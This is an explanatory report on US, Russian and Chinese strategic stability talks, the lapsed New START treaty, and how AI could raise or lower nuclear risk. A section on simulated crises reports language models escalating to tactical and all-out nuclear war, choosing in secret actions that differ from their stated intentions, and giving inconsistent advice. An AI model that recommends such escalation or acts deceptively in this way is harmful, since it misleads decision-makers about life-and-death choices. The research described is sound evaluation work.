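# Dialogue with Russia and China on strategic stability and AI

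## What are strategic stability talks, and who is talking to whom?

Strategic stability talks are official discussions in which nuclear-armed states try to reduce the risk of nuclear war and arms races between them. Washington and Moscow have held them on and off since the late 1960s. For most of that time, strategic stability was a matter between those two governments, but China's nuclear forces are now growing fast, and American officials want Beijing included in any future deal. Artificial intelligence (AI) has also become a subject of diplomacy, partly because armed forces are adopting it and partly because governments worry about accidents with the most capable systems. The last treaty that limited US and Russian nuclear forces expired in February 2026, and nobody is negotiating a replacement.

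### What "stability" means

Strategic stability, in its narrow sense, means that no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for more weapons. *Back from the Brink?* (Peczeli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), a reading guide for a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, summarizes work by Li Bin, a Chinese scholar of nuclear policy who attributes nearly this definition to one school of Chinese experts. A government can weaken the incentive to strike first while strengthening the incentive to race for more weapons, or the reverse.

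Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis is strongly tempted to strike first. Suppose two countries keep all their missiles in a few silos at known locations. Whichever country fires first can destroy the other's missiles on the ground, so in a crisis even a leader who does not want war has a reason to launch rather than risk losing the missiles. If both countries move some missiles onto submarines that nobody can find, a first strike no longer protects the attacker from retaliation, and waiting becomes much less dangerous. The weapons a state could still use after a first strike are its second-strike force, and crisis stability depends heavily on whether each government trusts its own force to survive.

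Arms-race stability depends on how strongly rival countries are tempted to build more weapons. If one country adds a hundred warheads and its rival, fearing for its second-strike force, adds a hundred more, both have spent a great deal and neither is safer. Something like this may already be happening. In *Nukes Without Limits?*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the former Pentagon official Austin Long argues for putting somewhat more warheads on existing US missiles, because China's expanding force gives American planners more targets to cover. Jane Vaynman, formerly of the State Department, objects in the same article that Russia and China would then add weapons too, leaving the United States with the same problem. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for nuclear limits, attributes China's build-up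 to Beijing's fear of a first strike and its wish to keep the ability to retaliate (*The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, 2026).

China's case also shows that the same change can make a crisis less dangerous and an arms race more likely. A larger force that is harder to destroy should make Chinese leaders less afraid of losing it, but it also gives the Pentagon a reason to add warheads.

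The other Chinese school that Li Bin describes uses the term more broadly, to mean the overall state of relations between countries, with nuclear weapons as one factor among several. Russian officials also use it broadly. *Рябков* (2026), a report in the Russian business daily Kommersant, carries a warning from Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister who handles arms control, that it would be rash to reduce the question to nuclear weapons when new kinds of arms are appearing. American officials have tied stability to limits that bind all three powers. Peczeli and colleagues summarise a February 2026 speech by Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, as a case for reciprocal restraint that covers Russia's whole arsenal and China's build-up. So two governments can both say they favour strategic stability talks and have quite different agendas in mind.

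### Dialogue, risk reduction and arms control

A strategic stability dialogue is a set of official talks about nuclear doctrine, forces and risks, which may or may not lead to a treaty. The parties need only officials with authority to speak, a date, and some willingness to explain what their forces are for. Neither side has to give up weapons, and either can walk away. The talks do have to go beyond brief contact between officials, and Ryabkov has drawn the same distinction. Mironov (2026), in *В МИД не видят возможности для возобновления диалога с США о стратстабильности*, a report for the Russian news site Vesti, quotes him in October 2026 as saying that Russia had no arms-control dialogue with the United States apart from occasional meetings of senior officials on the margins of gatherings such as the UN General Assembly.

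Risk reduction means measures such as hotlines and launch notices that lower the chance of accidental war without limiting weapons. The parties need a procedure that works at any hour, with an office at each end, equipment that both sides maintain, and agreement on which events call for a message. When New START expired, the United States and Russia had an arrangement for notifying each other of launches, as CFR noted. Such measures appeal to rivals largely because governments can accept them while continuing to build weapons.

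Arms control is far more demanding, because the parties agree to limit weapons or their use, usually with verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Negotiators have to settle what counts as a weapon, how many each side may have, what inspectors may see, and what happens when the parties disagree. In the United States, a treaty also needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. According to Vaynman, the advantage of a formal agreement over an informal understanding is that when one party cheats, everyone knows that it matters.

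Governments also make political promises that nobody can check. No first use is a promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict. A human control pledge is a promise that people, not AI, will make a specified military decision, such as whether to use nuclear weapons. Such pledges are easy to make. They can still be worth having, because a government that publicly breaks one faces consequences, but they are a poor basis for planning. For example, Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said on 12 February 2026 that Russia would respect New START's limits as long as the United States did, but his offer included no right to check compliance through inspections.

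The talks described so far are official, and their participants speak for their governments. In unofficial talks, which diplomats call "track two", academics, former officials and retired officers from each country meet without the power to commit anyone, so they can try out ideas that a serving diplomat could not raise. Ideas also pass between the two kinds of talks. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian, describes conversations with participants in unofficial US-China talks, among others. It then suggests that the official AI dialogue might take up common grades of risk and rules on which incidents each country must report and how quickly. These suggestions are informed speculation, and neither government has to follow them.

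### The treaty that expired and the arsenals that remain

New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces. According to CFR, it allowed each country 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and 1,550 deployed warheads. The limits covered strategic weapons, roughly those with the range to reach the other country's homeland, but not shorter-range battlefield weapons or warheads in storage. In 2021, Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended the treaty for five years, the only extension it allowed. On-site inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never restarted. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

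Those ceilings are official, but the figures for what each country actually has come from outside experts. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) put the US force in February 2026 at more than 1,550 warheads on nearly 700 missiles and bombers. That total does not necessarily mean the United States had broken the treaty, because New START counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. The same month, Kimball put the number of launchers at fewer than 800 each for the United States and Russia, an estimated 550 for China, and about 100 for Britain and France combined.

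The figure of 550 launchers for China does not show how many warheads it has, because one missile can carry several warheads and a silo can be empty. China does not publish a warhead count. The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang argues, in an article that Peczeli and colleagues summarise, that secrecy has long been part of China's approach to arms control. If Lavrov's promise still holds, Russia should have no more than 1,550 deployed warheads under the treaty's counting rules, but American inspectors can no longer check this on site.

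Now that the limits are gone, stored warheads matter as much as deployed ones. By some estimates that CFR cites, the United States could deploy another 1,900 weapons from its stockpile within a decade, and Russia has even more warheads in reserve. China would have to build most of its increase. According to CFR's article, Chinese forces could still reach parity with American ones by 2035, though this projection depends on what the United States does in the meantime.

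Britain and France, two of the five countries in these counts, rarely appear in the argument except as part of the P5, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The other three are the United States, Russia and China. The P5 are also the only states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, and all five have agreed that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one.

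Besides warhead counts, nuclear powers have to discuss command and control, meaning the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state orders, uses or holds back its nuclear weapons. The system must prevent any launch the leadership has not ordered and promptly carry out any launch it has. The United States and Russia are both digitising their systems. Under New START, each had also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and other means of monitoring. Without that promise, CFR warns, analysts who see an early-warning satellite stop working could suspect that an attack is under way. Halving both arsenals would not remove that danger. Command and control is also where military AI bears most directly on nuclear talks, because software that sorts warnings or advises commanders would be part of it.

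### Three tracks

The "talks with Russia and China" are three sets of talks with different members and subjects, though news coverage often treats them as one. Progress in one set is little evidence of progress in the others.

US-Russian nuclear talks are the oldest. On the day New START expired in February 2026, Donald Trump wrote that American experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", and the two governments had reportedly agreed to keep talking. But the Arms Control Association noted that no negotiations were under way, and since May Moscow has said that it has no strategic stability dialogue with Washington.

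Since Trump's first term, the United States has sought nuclear talks that include China. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said in February that real arms control was impossible without China. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Beijing has consistently rejected three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. But at the summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the three countries agreed to talk. The official text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), commits them to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It contains no date or agenda and does not mention reductions. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, said the three would stay in touch at working level. Putin conceded that the declaration set no ambitious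 goals and that nobody would be forced to comply.

A day later Ryabkov lowered expectations further. In RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026), he said the summit could become a starting point, but he saw no grounds for saying that formal talks would begin, either with the United States alone or among the three. This does not flatly contradict the declaration, since he was asked about arms control and the leaders had promised only a conversation about risk. Still, his answer suggests that Russia is not preparing for formal talks soon.

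Washington and Beijing could also hold nuclear talks without Russia. Kimball wrote in February that he saw no indication that Trump's team had proposed such talks since returning to office in 2025. China's refusal of a three-way treaty is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to an offer of two-way talks.

The AI talks are between the United States and China and don't include Russia. China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September, during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents, with the next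 round due in November. The White House calls this US-China AI Dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has described its purpose as sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Both concern the safety of AI systems in general, and his description does not mention nuclear command and control. The Shenzhen declaration does not mention AI, although Reuters reported Trump as saying that he and Xi had agreed there that guardrails for AI were good. The two subjects stayed separate even when all three leaders met. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the November round as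 due that month.

| Track | Members | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US-Russian nuclear talks | United States, Russia | No dialogue, only occasional meetings around UN events. Moscow sees no grounds for formal talks. |
| Nuclear talks that include China | United States, Russia, China | A promise from Shenzhen to discuss nuclear risks, with no date. China still rejects three-way reductions. |
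| AI talks | United States, China | First exchange in September, and agreement on a dialogue and an AI incident channel. On 24 November the next round was still due that month. |

Russia remains willing in principle to discuss strategic stability but is not holding any such dialogue. Ryabkov declared it open to dialogue in August, in RIA Novosti's *Россия открыта для диалога по стратегической стабильности, заявил Рябков* (2026), and in October he hoped for direct contacts at some point in the future. China still will not discuss cutting its arsenal alongside Russia and the United States, but this year it opened a new official channel with Washington on AI. The common picture of a willing Russia and an unwilling China is therefore only partly true in December, and was more accurate in February.

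## How could AI make nuclear war more or less likely?

AI could make nuclear war more likely by helping one country find another's hidden missiles and submarines, by adding errors to early-warning systems, by rushing or misleading leaders, and by helping hackers break into nuclear command and control systems. In each case, similar technology could also make war less likely, for example by screening out false alarms. The net effect depends largely on how governments use AI, and they publish little about that.

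### Finding hidden missiles and submarines

Much of a second-strike force survives by hiding its missiles, either in submarines or on trucks that move them around on land. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, an interview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the two researchers accept that AI could plausibly erode this protection by combining data from huge numbers of sensors to track submarines, and by picking out mobile missiles in satellite images.

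A country that could find nearly all of a rival's weapons might try to destroy them in a first strike. But better tracking becomes dangerous well before that point. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that a government that merely fears for its missiles may keep them ready to launch at short notice and take ambiguous signs of attack more seriously. Such a government may also build more missiles, and this fear is part of the reason for China's expansion. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) described larger arsenals as one way to offset better tracking. The United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their investment in finding mobile missiles at the time.

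Finding every weapon is very hard. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that the ocean is vast and noisy, and that an attacker has to locate every submarine at the same time. On land, missile crews can use tunnels, decoys and camouflage, move at night, or attack the satellites used to track them. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 100 mobile missiles and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. On average five survive, and the chance that none survives is about 0.6%. Even if the attacker's chance rises to 99% per missile, at least one survives 63% of the time, and one missile can carry several warheads. This calculation assumes that each missile's survival is independent of the others'. In practice, a new sensor might expose many missiles at once, or a good decoy might save many.

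Pimpale (2026) is more worried, arguing in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a country with a large lead in AI could become able to disarm its rivals. Nuclear forces also change slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first of the new American Columbia-class submarines began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If AI greatly speeds up science, a government could learn that its submarines can be tracked and still need years to replace them. This would require both a breakthrough in sensing and the failure of every countermeasure. For now, fear of such a breakthrough is probably the bigger danger.

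A country could also use AI to hide its missiles, by choosing less predictable routes for the mobile ones or designing more convincing decoys. Now that American and Russian inspectors no longer visit each other's bases, AI could help each government count the other's missiles more reliably from satellite images.

### Early warning and false alarms

Early-warning systems use satellites and radars to look for missile launches. American systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), and AI could improve how they process, verify and present the information. Software that quickly compared data from several sensors might expose a false alarm sooner, and leave a president more time to think when an alarm was real.

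The difficulty is that nuclear attacks are extremely rare, so even a very good detector will produce far more false alarms than real ones. Here is an illustrative example, whose numbers do not describe any real system. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million. A detector catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over a million days, there will be about one attack, which the detector will almost certainly catch, and about 100 false alarms. The chance that an alarm means an attack is therefore:

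0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1%

This detector gives a false alarm only about once in 27 years, but about 99% of its alarms are false. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the example.

| Change to the illustrative example | Chance that an alarm means attack |
|---|---|
| No change | 1% |
| The detector catches every attack | 1% |
| False alarms fall to one day in a million | 50% |
| Two independent detectors both sound an alarm | 99% |
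| Two detectors both sound an alarm, but half of the first one's false alarms also set off the second | 2% |
| The chance of attack that day is one in 1,000 | 91% |

Improving an automated warning system to catch a few more attacks hardly changes how likely its alarms are to be real. Cutting false alarms helps much more, and so does adding a second detector that fails for different reasons. Two AI systems that learned from the same data, or that rely on the same satellite, may make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement would be very weak evidence of an attack. Governments would also struggle to measure these error rates, because it takes decades to observe a fault that occurs once in 27 years, and nobody has recordings of a large nuclear attack on which to train or test a detector.

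Human review helps only if the reviewer has information that the detector does not use. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, received a satellite warning of a handful of American missiles. He correctly judged it false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. An officer who sees only "attack detected, 99% reliable" cannot make that judgment, because the message doesn't give the number of missiles. The officer might also misread the 99% as the chance that an attack is under way, even if it is only the chance that the detector would report a real attack.

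The last row of the table shows why false alarms are most dangerous in a crisis. Officers should take an alarm more seriously on a day when war is more likely, but they have to guess how likely it is, and they can guess badly. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop Again*, describe a Soviet computer program, VRYAN, that assessed the risk of an American first strike. They link over-reliance on such systems to a scare in November 1983, when Soviet forces raised their readiness in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer. If officers in the example wrongly believed that the daily risk of war was one in 1,000, they would put the chance that an alarm was real at 91% when it was still 1%.

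False alarms matter more to a country that plans to launch on warning, meaning before incoming warheads land. Van der Horst and Niu write in *Navigating Multipolarity* that American officials suspect China may be moving towards this posture. If the officials are right, the quality of China's sensors also affects American safety.

Some American analysts would go further and automate retaliation. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise their argument, stealthy cruise missiles, hypersonic weapons and underwater drones leave less time to respond, so a first strike might destroy command and control before leaders could act. A system that guaranteed retaliation, like the Soviet Union's Dead Hand, would make such a strike pointless. It might even let leaders wait out a doubtful alarm, because retaliation would be assured even if they delayed. Governments could also be tempted to automate retaliation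 to strengthen their threats. As *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) explains, Schwartz and Horowitz's survey experiments suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more credible precisely because they reduce human control.

The risk then depends on what triggers a launch. A system that launched whenever the example's detector sounded an alarm would start about 100 nuclear wars for every real attack it responded to. A system that waited for nuclear explosions on its own country's territory would be much harder to trigger falsely, but if a fault caused it to launch, nobody would be able to object.

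### Advice to leaders

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. It adds that language models may still shape the assessments and options that reach those humans. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* similarly warns that AI throughout command and control systems could give leaders false confidence in the information they see. Even a president who makes the final decision personally may be choosing from a list of options that software has narrowed.

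AI could save time in a nuclear crisis, but leaders would not necessarily get more time to decide. If software cut the analysis of a warning from eight minutes to two, the president could have six more minutes to ask questions and call the other side, or commanders could come to expect a decision six minutes sooner. In 2025, US Air Force and Space Force officials described faster decision-making as one of AI's benefits, according to The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*. The saved time would make a crisis safer only if governments kept some of it for deliberation, which they would probably have to agree to in advance.

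People may also trust the advice too much and discount evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. Both conditions could easily hold for a tired officer using a system that usually works well.

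But soldiers may do better than the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, seven or ten seconds to tell whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then offered advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the cadets could change their answers. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022.

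Cadets changed their answers about 60% as often as civilians. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when testing was still under way, while the amount of testing hardly affected civilians. Civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials where they could have checked the answer themselves.

This is encouraging, but it may be weaker evidence about military training than it seems. The cadets were better at the task from the start, with 77% of their practice answers correct against 52% for the civilians, and people who do little better than chance have good reason to take advice. Sorting aircraft silhouettes for a few bonus points on a course is also very different from advising a president.

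Too little trust in automated systems can also kill people. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting a correct identification by the ship's computer, according to Kahn and colleagues. They also report earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This is a problem for early warning, because operators get less practice in doubting a system as it improves.

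### Cyberattacks on command and control

A cyberattack could endanger a second-strike force without damaging its missiles. If technicians found hostile software in a network that carries launch orders during a crisis, they might not be able to tell whether the intruder was spying or preparing to block the orders. Leaders who thought the network could fail within the hour would have a reason to use their weapons while orders could still get through. An intruder could also feed false data to warning systems, causing the kind of false alarm described above. AI could make these attacks easier by finding software flaws faster and adapting an intrusion as defenders respond.

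Some military planners want to disrupt missiles before launch, an approach known as "left of launch". In 2026 The New Republic reported growing use of AI in systems that predict launches and in systems that could prevent a first strike. Stopping a missile before launch could save lives, but a government that suspects its missiles won't work has much the same fear as one that suspects a rival has found them.

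American nuclear command and control consists of an estimated 250 separate systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). An intruder therefore has many places to try, but one break-in is unlikely to disable everything. Defenders can use AI too, to find flaws before an enemy does and to spot intrusions. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, calls on every nuclear-armed country to review its own systems with AI in mind. Each government could do this without waiting for talks.

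It is hard to say whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Governments hide both their intrusions and the weaknesses they discover, so outsiders have much less evidence on this question than on automation bias.

### What language models do in simulated crises

Researchers have tested AI advice more directly by putting language models in charge of imaginary countries. The best-known early study, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, used five models that are now obsolete. All five escalated, though peaceful actions remained more common and nuclear strikes were rare, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

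Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate test in 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both models announced an intention and then secretly chose an action that could differ from it. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and random accidents sometimes made a chosen action more extreme.

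At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and at least one side threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 76%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases an accident pushed GPT-5.2's already extreme choice to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Deadlines seemed to make nuclear use much more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, although the scenarios differed in other ways too.

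The 95% figure is a poor guide to how often the same models would recommend nuclear use in other settings, because Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. In some scenarios, a leader was also told that the opportunity might not come again.

Jensen and colleagues at the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI got a very different result in August 2026. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose from five options, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. The share of answers in which a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

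The two studies' results differ partly because Payne counts games, which averaged about 31 choices each, while Jensen and colleagues count single answers. If every choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of Payne's games would include it. The rules of his game, the models and the scenarios presumably account for much of the remaining gap.

The more worrying finding in the August study is that models answered inconsistently. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Some of that difference may be reasonable, since countries have different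 doctrines, and the study had no human answers for comparison.

The language a model works in can affect how often it chooses a simulated nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a single decision in a game where launching always won and the enemy could not retaliate. When its side was already winning and had no need to strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a separate test with an English prompt, an instruction to reason in Japanese rather than English cut launches from 93% to 37%. Five of the models launched in most runs in either language. Touchent presented the problem as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, so these rates do not show what the models would tell a real official.

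Language models aren't hawkish in every simulation. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with people in four simulations of real-world crises. The models made similar choices to the people at first and then diverged, but their explanations focused on stability, coordination and reducing risk.

These simulations don't show how often Washington, Moscow or Beijing would use nuclear weapons. Unlike models, leaders have allies, domestic rivals and families, and they could die in a war they start. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) says its main aim is not to show that models behave like human decision-makers or states. Simulations are more useful for testing a tool that a government might buy. If a program recommends a nuclear threat on one run and restraint on the next, or changes its advice because of a deadline, officials should find that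 out before a crisis. They would need to test the exact system they plan to use, with its own instructions and data. Newer models have already replaced the ones Payne tested, as he expected.

### What the three countries are doing

The public evidence is best for the United States, but even there it is patchy. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon is replacing many parts of its nuclear command and control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* states that AI is already used to maintain the warhead stockpile and in some components of command and control. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wrote in September 2026 that AI was entering nuclear systems before the necessary safeguards were in place. These descriptions come from outside groups and do not establish what any particular program does when a warning arrives.

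According to Kahn and colleagues, US Central Command reportedly made extensive use of an AI system called Maven in the conventional war against Iran, giving senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. This suggests that American commanders are getting used to making urgent decisions with AI, though it does not show that Maven has any nuclear role.

The evidence on China is less direct. The Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence research body, cites a February 2026 analysis by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that describes Chinese work on AI for managing warships, language models for assessing threats, and unmanned systems for surveillance and attack. None of these examples is part of nuclear command and control. Kahn and colleagues list Russia, China and the United States among the powers experimenting with AI decision aids in their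 command structures, but they are discussing conventional combat. Dead Hand shows that Soviet planners were willing to automate part of nuclear retaliation, but it long predates modern AI and is weak evidence of what Russia does now.

Official assurances also leave much unresolved. The American officials in The War Zone's report said that humans would always be "in" or at least "on" the loop, and that a machine alone would never decide to use nuclear weapons. A person in the loop has to approve an action, while a person on the loop supervises and can step in. Supervision is a much weaker safeguard if the person has only a few seconds to object.

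## Have US talks with Russia resumed, and why did they stall?

Talks resumed briefly in February 2026, when American and Russian officials met several times to discuss nuclear weapons. For a few weeks a regular dialogue looked possible. By late May Sergei Ryabkov was calling the dialogue closed, and he said repeatedly through the autumn that none existed. The war in Ukraine and the American wish to include China both helped stall the talks. The two governments also disagree about which weapons the talks should cover, as they already did in 2021.

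### The 2021 dialogue

Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin launched the last formal strategic stability dialogue at a summit in Geneva in June 2021. Its purpose was to "lay the groundwork for future arms control and risk reduction measures", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). Officials met in July and September 2021 and again in January 2022. At the September meeting they set up two working groups, one on principles and objectives for future arms control and the other on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects", a phrase broad enough to include non-nuclear weapons.

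This arrangement let each side pursue its own agenda. The Americans wanted an eventual agreement to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including the shorter-range ones that New START left out. The Russians also wanted to discuss non-nuclear weapons, missile defence and outer space, arguing that these all affect strategic stability. The working groups had less than five months to narrow these differences before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Washington then broke off the dialogue, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) recounts.

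In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its NATO allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine (AP, *Russia and US discussed nuclear arms and agreed talks need to start*, 2026). Russia stopped exchanging data and holding consultations under the treaty but promised to respect its limits. By then the Biden administration wanted to keep arms control separate from the war, but Moscow refused (Aris, *Moscow has closed the Ukraine ceasefire dialogue with the US*, 2026). Tara Drozdenko of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, sees the suspension as an attempt to use the treaty as leverage against US aid to Ukraine (*The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*, 2026).

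### Alaska and Putin's one-year offer

Donald Trump seemed keen to revive nuclear talks when he returned to office. In July 2025 he told a reporter from the Russian news agency TASS that New START was "not an agreement you want expiring" and that his government was starting to work on it. Liang (2025) reports in *Trump, Putin Signal Arms Control Interest* that the war in Ukraine dominated Trump's summit with Vladimir Putin in Alaska on 15 August. The summit ended without an agreement, and a planned lunch between the larger delegations never took place.

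Trump later said that he and Putin had talked about a nuclear deal that would include China, but that negotiations could wait until the war in Ukraine was over. Putin had also put steps towards peace before agreements on strategic weapons. So both leaders were leaving nuclear talks for later, although New START had less than six months left.

On 22 September Putin made a more concrete proposal, that Russia and the United States both keep to New START's central limits for one year after the treaty expired. On the podcast The Trialogue, Fyodor Lukyanov, a Russian foreign-policy analyst, called this a rational position because it would give the two governments another year to think about what they could do together. Trump at first called the proposal a "good idea". But on 4 February 2026, the day before the treaty expired, the Russian foreign ministry said that Washington had still not formally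 replied, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Trump answered the next day with a post that called for a new treaty and described New START as badly negotiated.

Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, had just argued for accepting. She warned the Senate Armed Services Committee on 3 February that Russia could load stored warheads onto its missiles faster than the United States could. The United States would then face a rapid Russian expansion while also trying to respond to China's.

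The offer required little of Russia, however. Russian officials had been saying since 2023 that Russia observed the limits anyway, and the offer did not include inspections. It would also have left Russia free to build the shorter-range weapons that worry American officials most. Washington would have learned little about whether Russia wanted a serious treaty by accepting the offer, but it would also have given up little, unless Trump planned to deploy more warheads within the year.

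In February, at least, both governments seemed to be doing roughly what Putin had proposed, though they had not agreed to it. Lavrov told the Russian parliament he had reason to believe the United States was in no hurry to exceed the limits. Thomas DiNanno said the United States kept warheads in reserve and could use that capacity "if directed by the president".

### The meetings of February 2026

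On 4 and 5 February, Russian, Ukrainian and American delegations met in Abu Dhabi to discuss ending the war. The Americans and Russians also discussed New START. The news site Axios reported that they had considered an informal deal to observe the treaty's limits for at least six months. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, confirmed that the subject had come up and said both sides saw the need to start talks as soon as possible. He also said any extension would have to be formal, although Putin's own offer had been for an informal arrangement.

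Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control and non-proliferation, said on 17 February that he knew of no such deal and that the matter was still up to the president, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026).

The one firm result from Abu Dhabi was an agreement between the US and Russia to resume the high-level military dialogue that had lapsed in autumn 2021. The US European Command announced it on 5 February, after its head, General Alexus Grynkewich, met Russian and Ukrainian officers there, according to European Pravda's *US and Russia agree to resume high-level military-to-military dialogue* (2026). The command said the dialogue would make each side's actions easier to understand, help prevent escalation and keep the militaries in regular contact while peace talks went on. It did not mention nuclear limits. The two militaries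 already had an emergency line for avoiding accidental clashes, which had stayed open throughout the war, according to The Week's *US, Russia restart military dialogue as treaty ends*. The new agreement added regular conversations between senior officers.

It is unclear whether those conversations still take place. The February announcement shows that the two sides agreed to talk, which is weak evidence about whether they were still talking in December. In October, Ryabkov left the military dialogue out of his list of remaining contacts, but he was describing contacts on arms control, so the omission does not show that the dialogue has lapsed.

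Talks about nuclear weapons themselves came later in February. The Americans held separate meetings with Russia and China in Washington, which a senior State Department official called "preparatory". On 23 February they met a Russian delegation in Geneva, and the official said they would meet the Chinese the next day. Arab News' *US meeting Russia, China teams in Geneva on nuclear issue* (2026) quotes the official as calling the Geneva meetings "a little bit more substantive" than those in Washington. The official did not say which weapons or limits the delegations had discussed.

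The official said the "next logical, natural step" was to bring the subject to the P5, but that Washington was also open to two-way talks and other groupings. It had spoken to Britain and France several times in recent weeks.

The Geneva meetings are the best evidence for the view that Russia was talking again. But they were separate meetings with separate delegations, and officials seem to have been looking for a format for negotiations that had not yet begun. The American official said nothing to suggest that the meetings had produced a shared agenda or a date for the next round.

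### How the contacts broke down

Ryabkov already sounded pessimistic in a speech to a Moscow discussion club on 16 April (*Is There a Future for Arms Control*, 2026). He said Washington had "categorically rejected" Putin's offer and was promoting unrealistic and vague alternatives. He described the American idea of multilateral negotiations as talking "from a position of strength", only about nuclear weapons, and only if China took part. He still called arms control a useful tool that could serve Russia's security under certain conditions.

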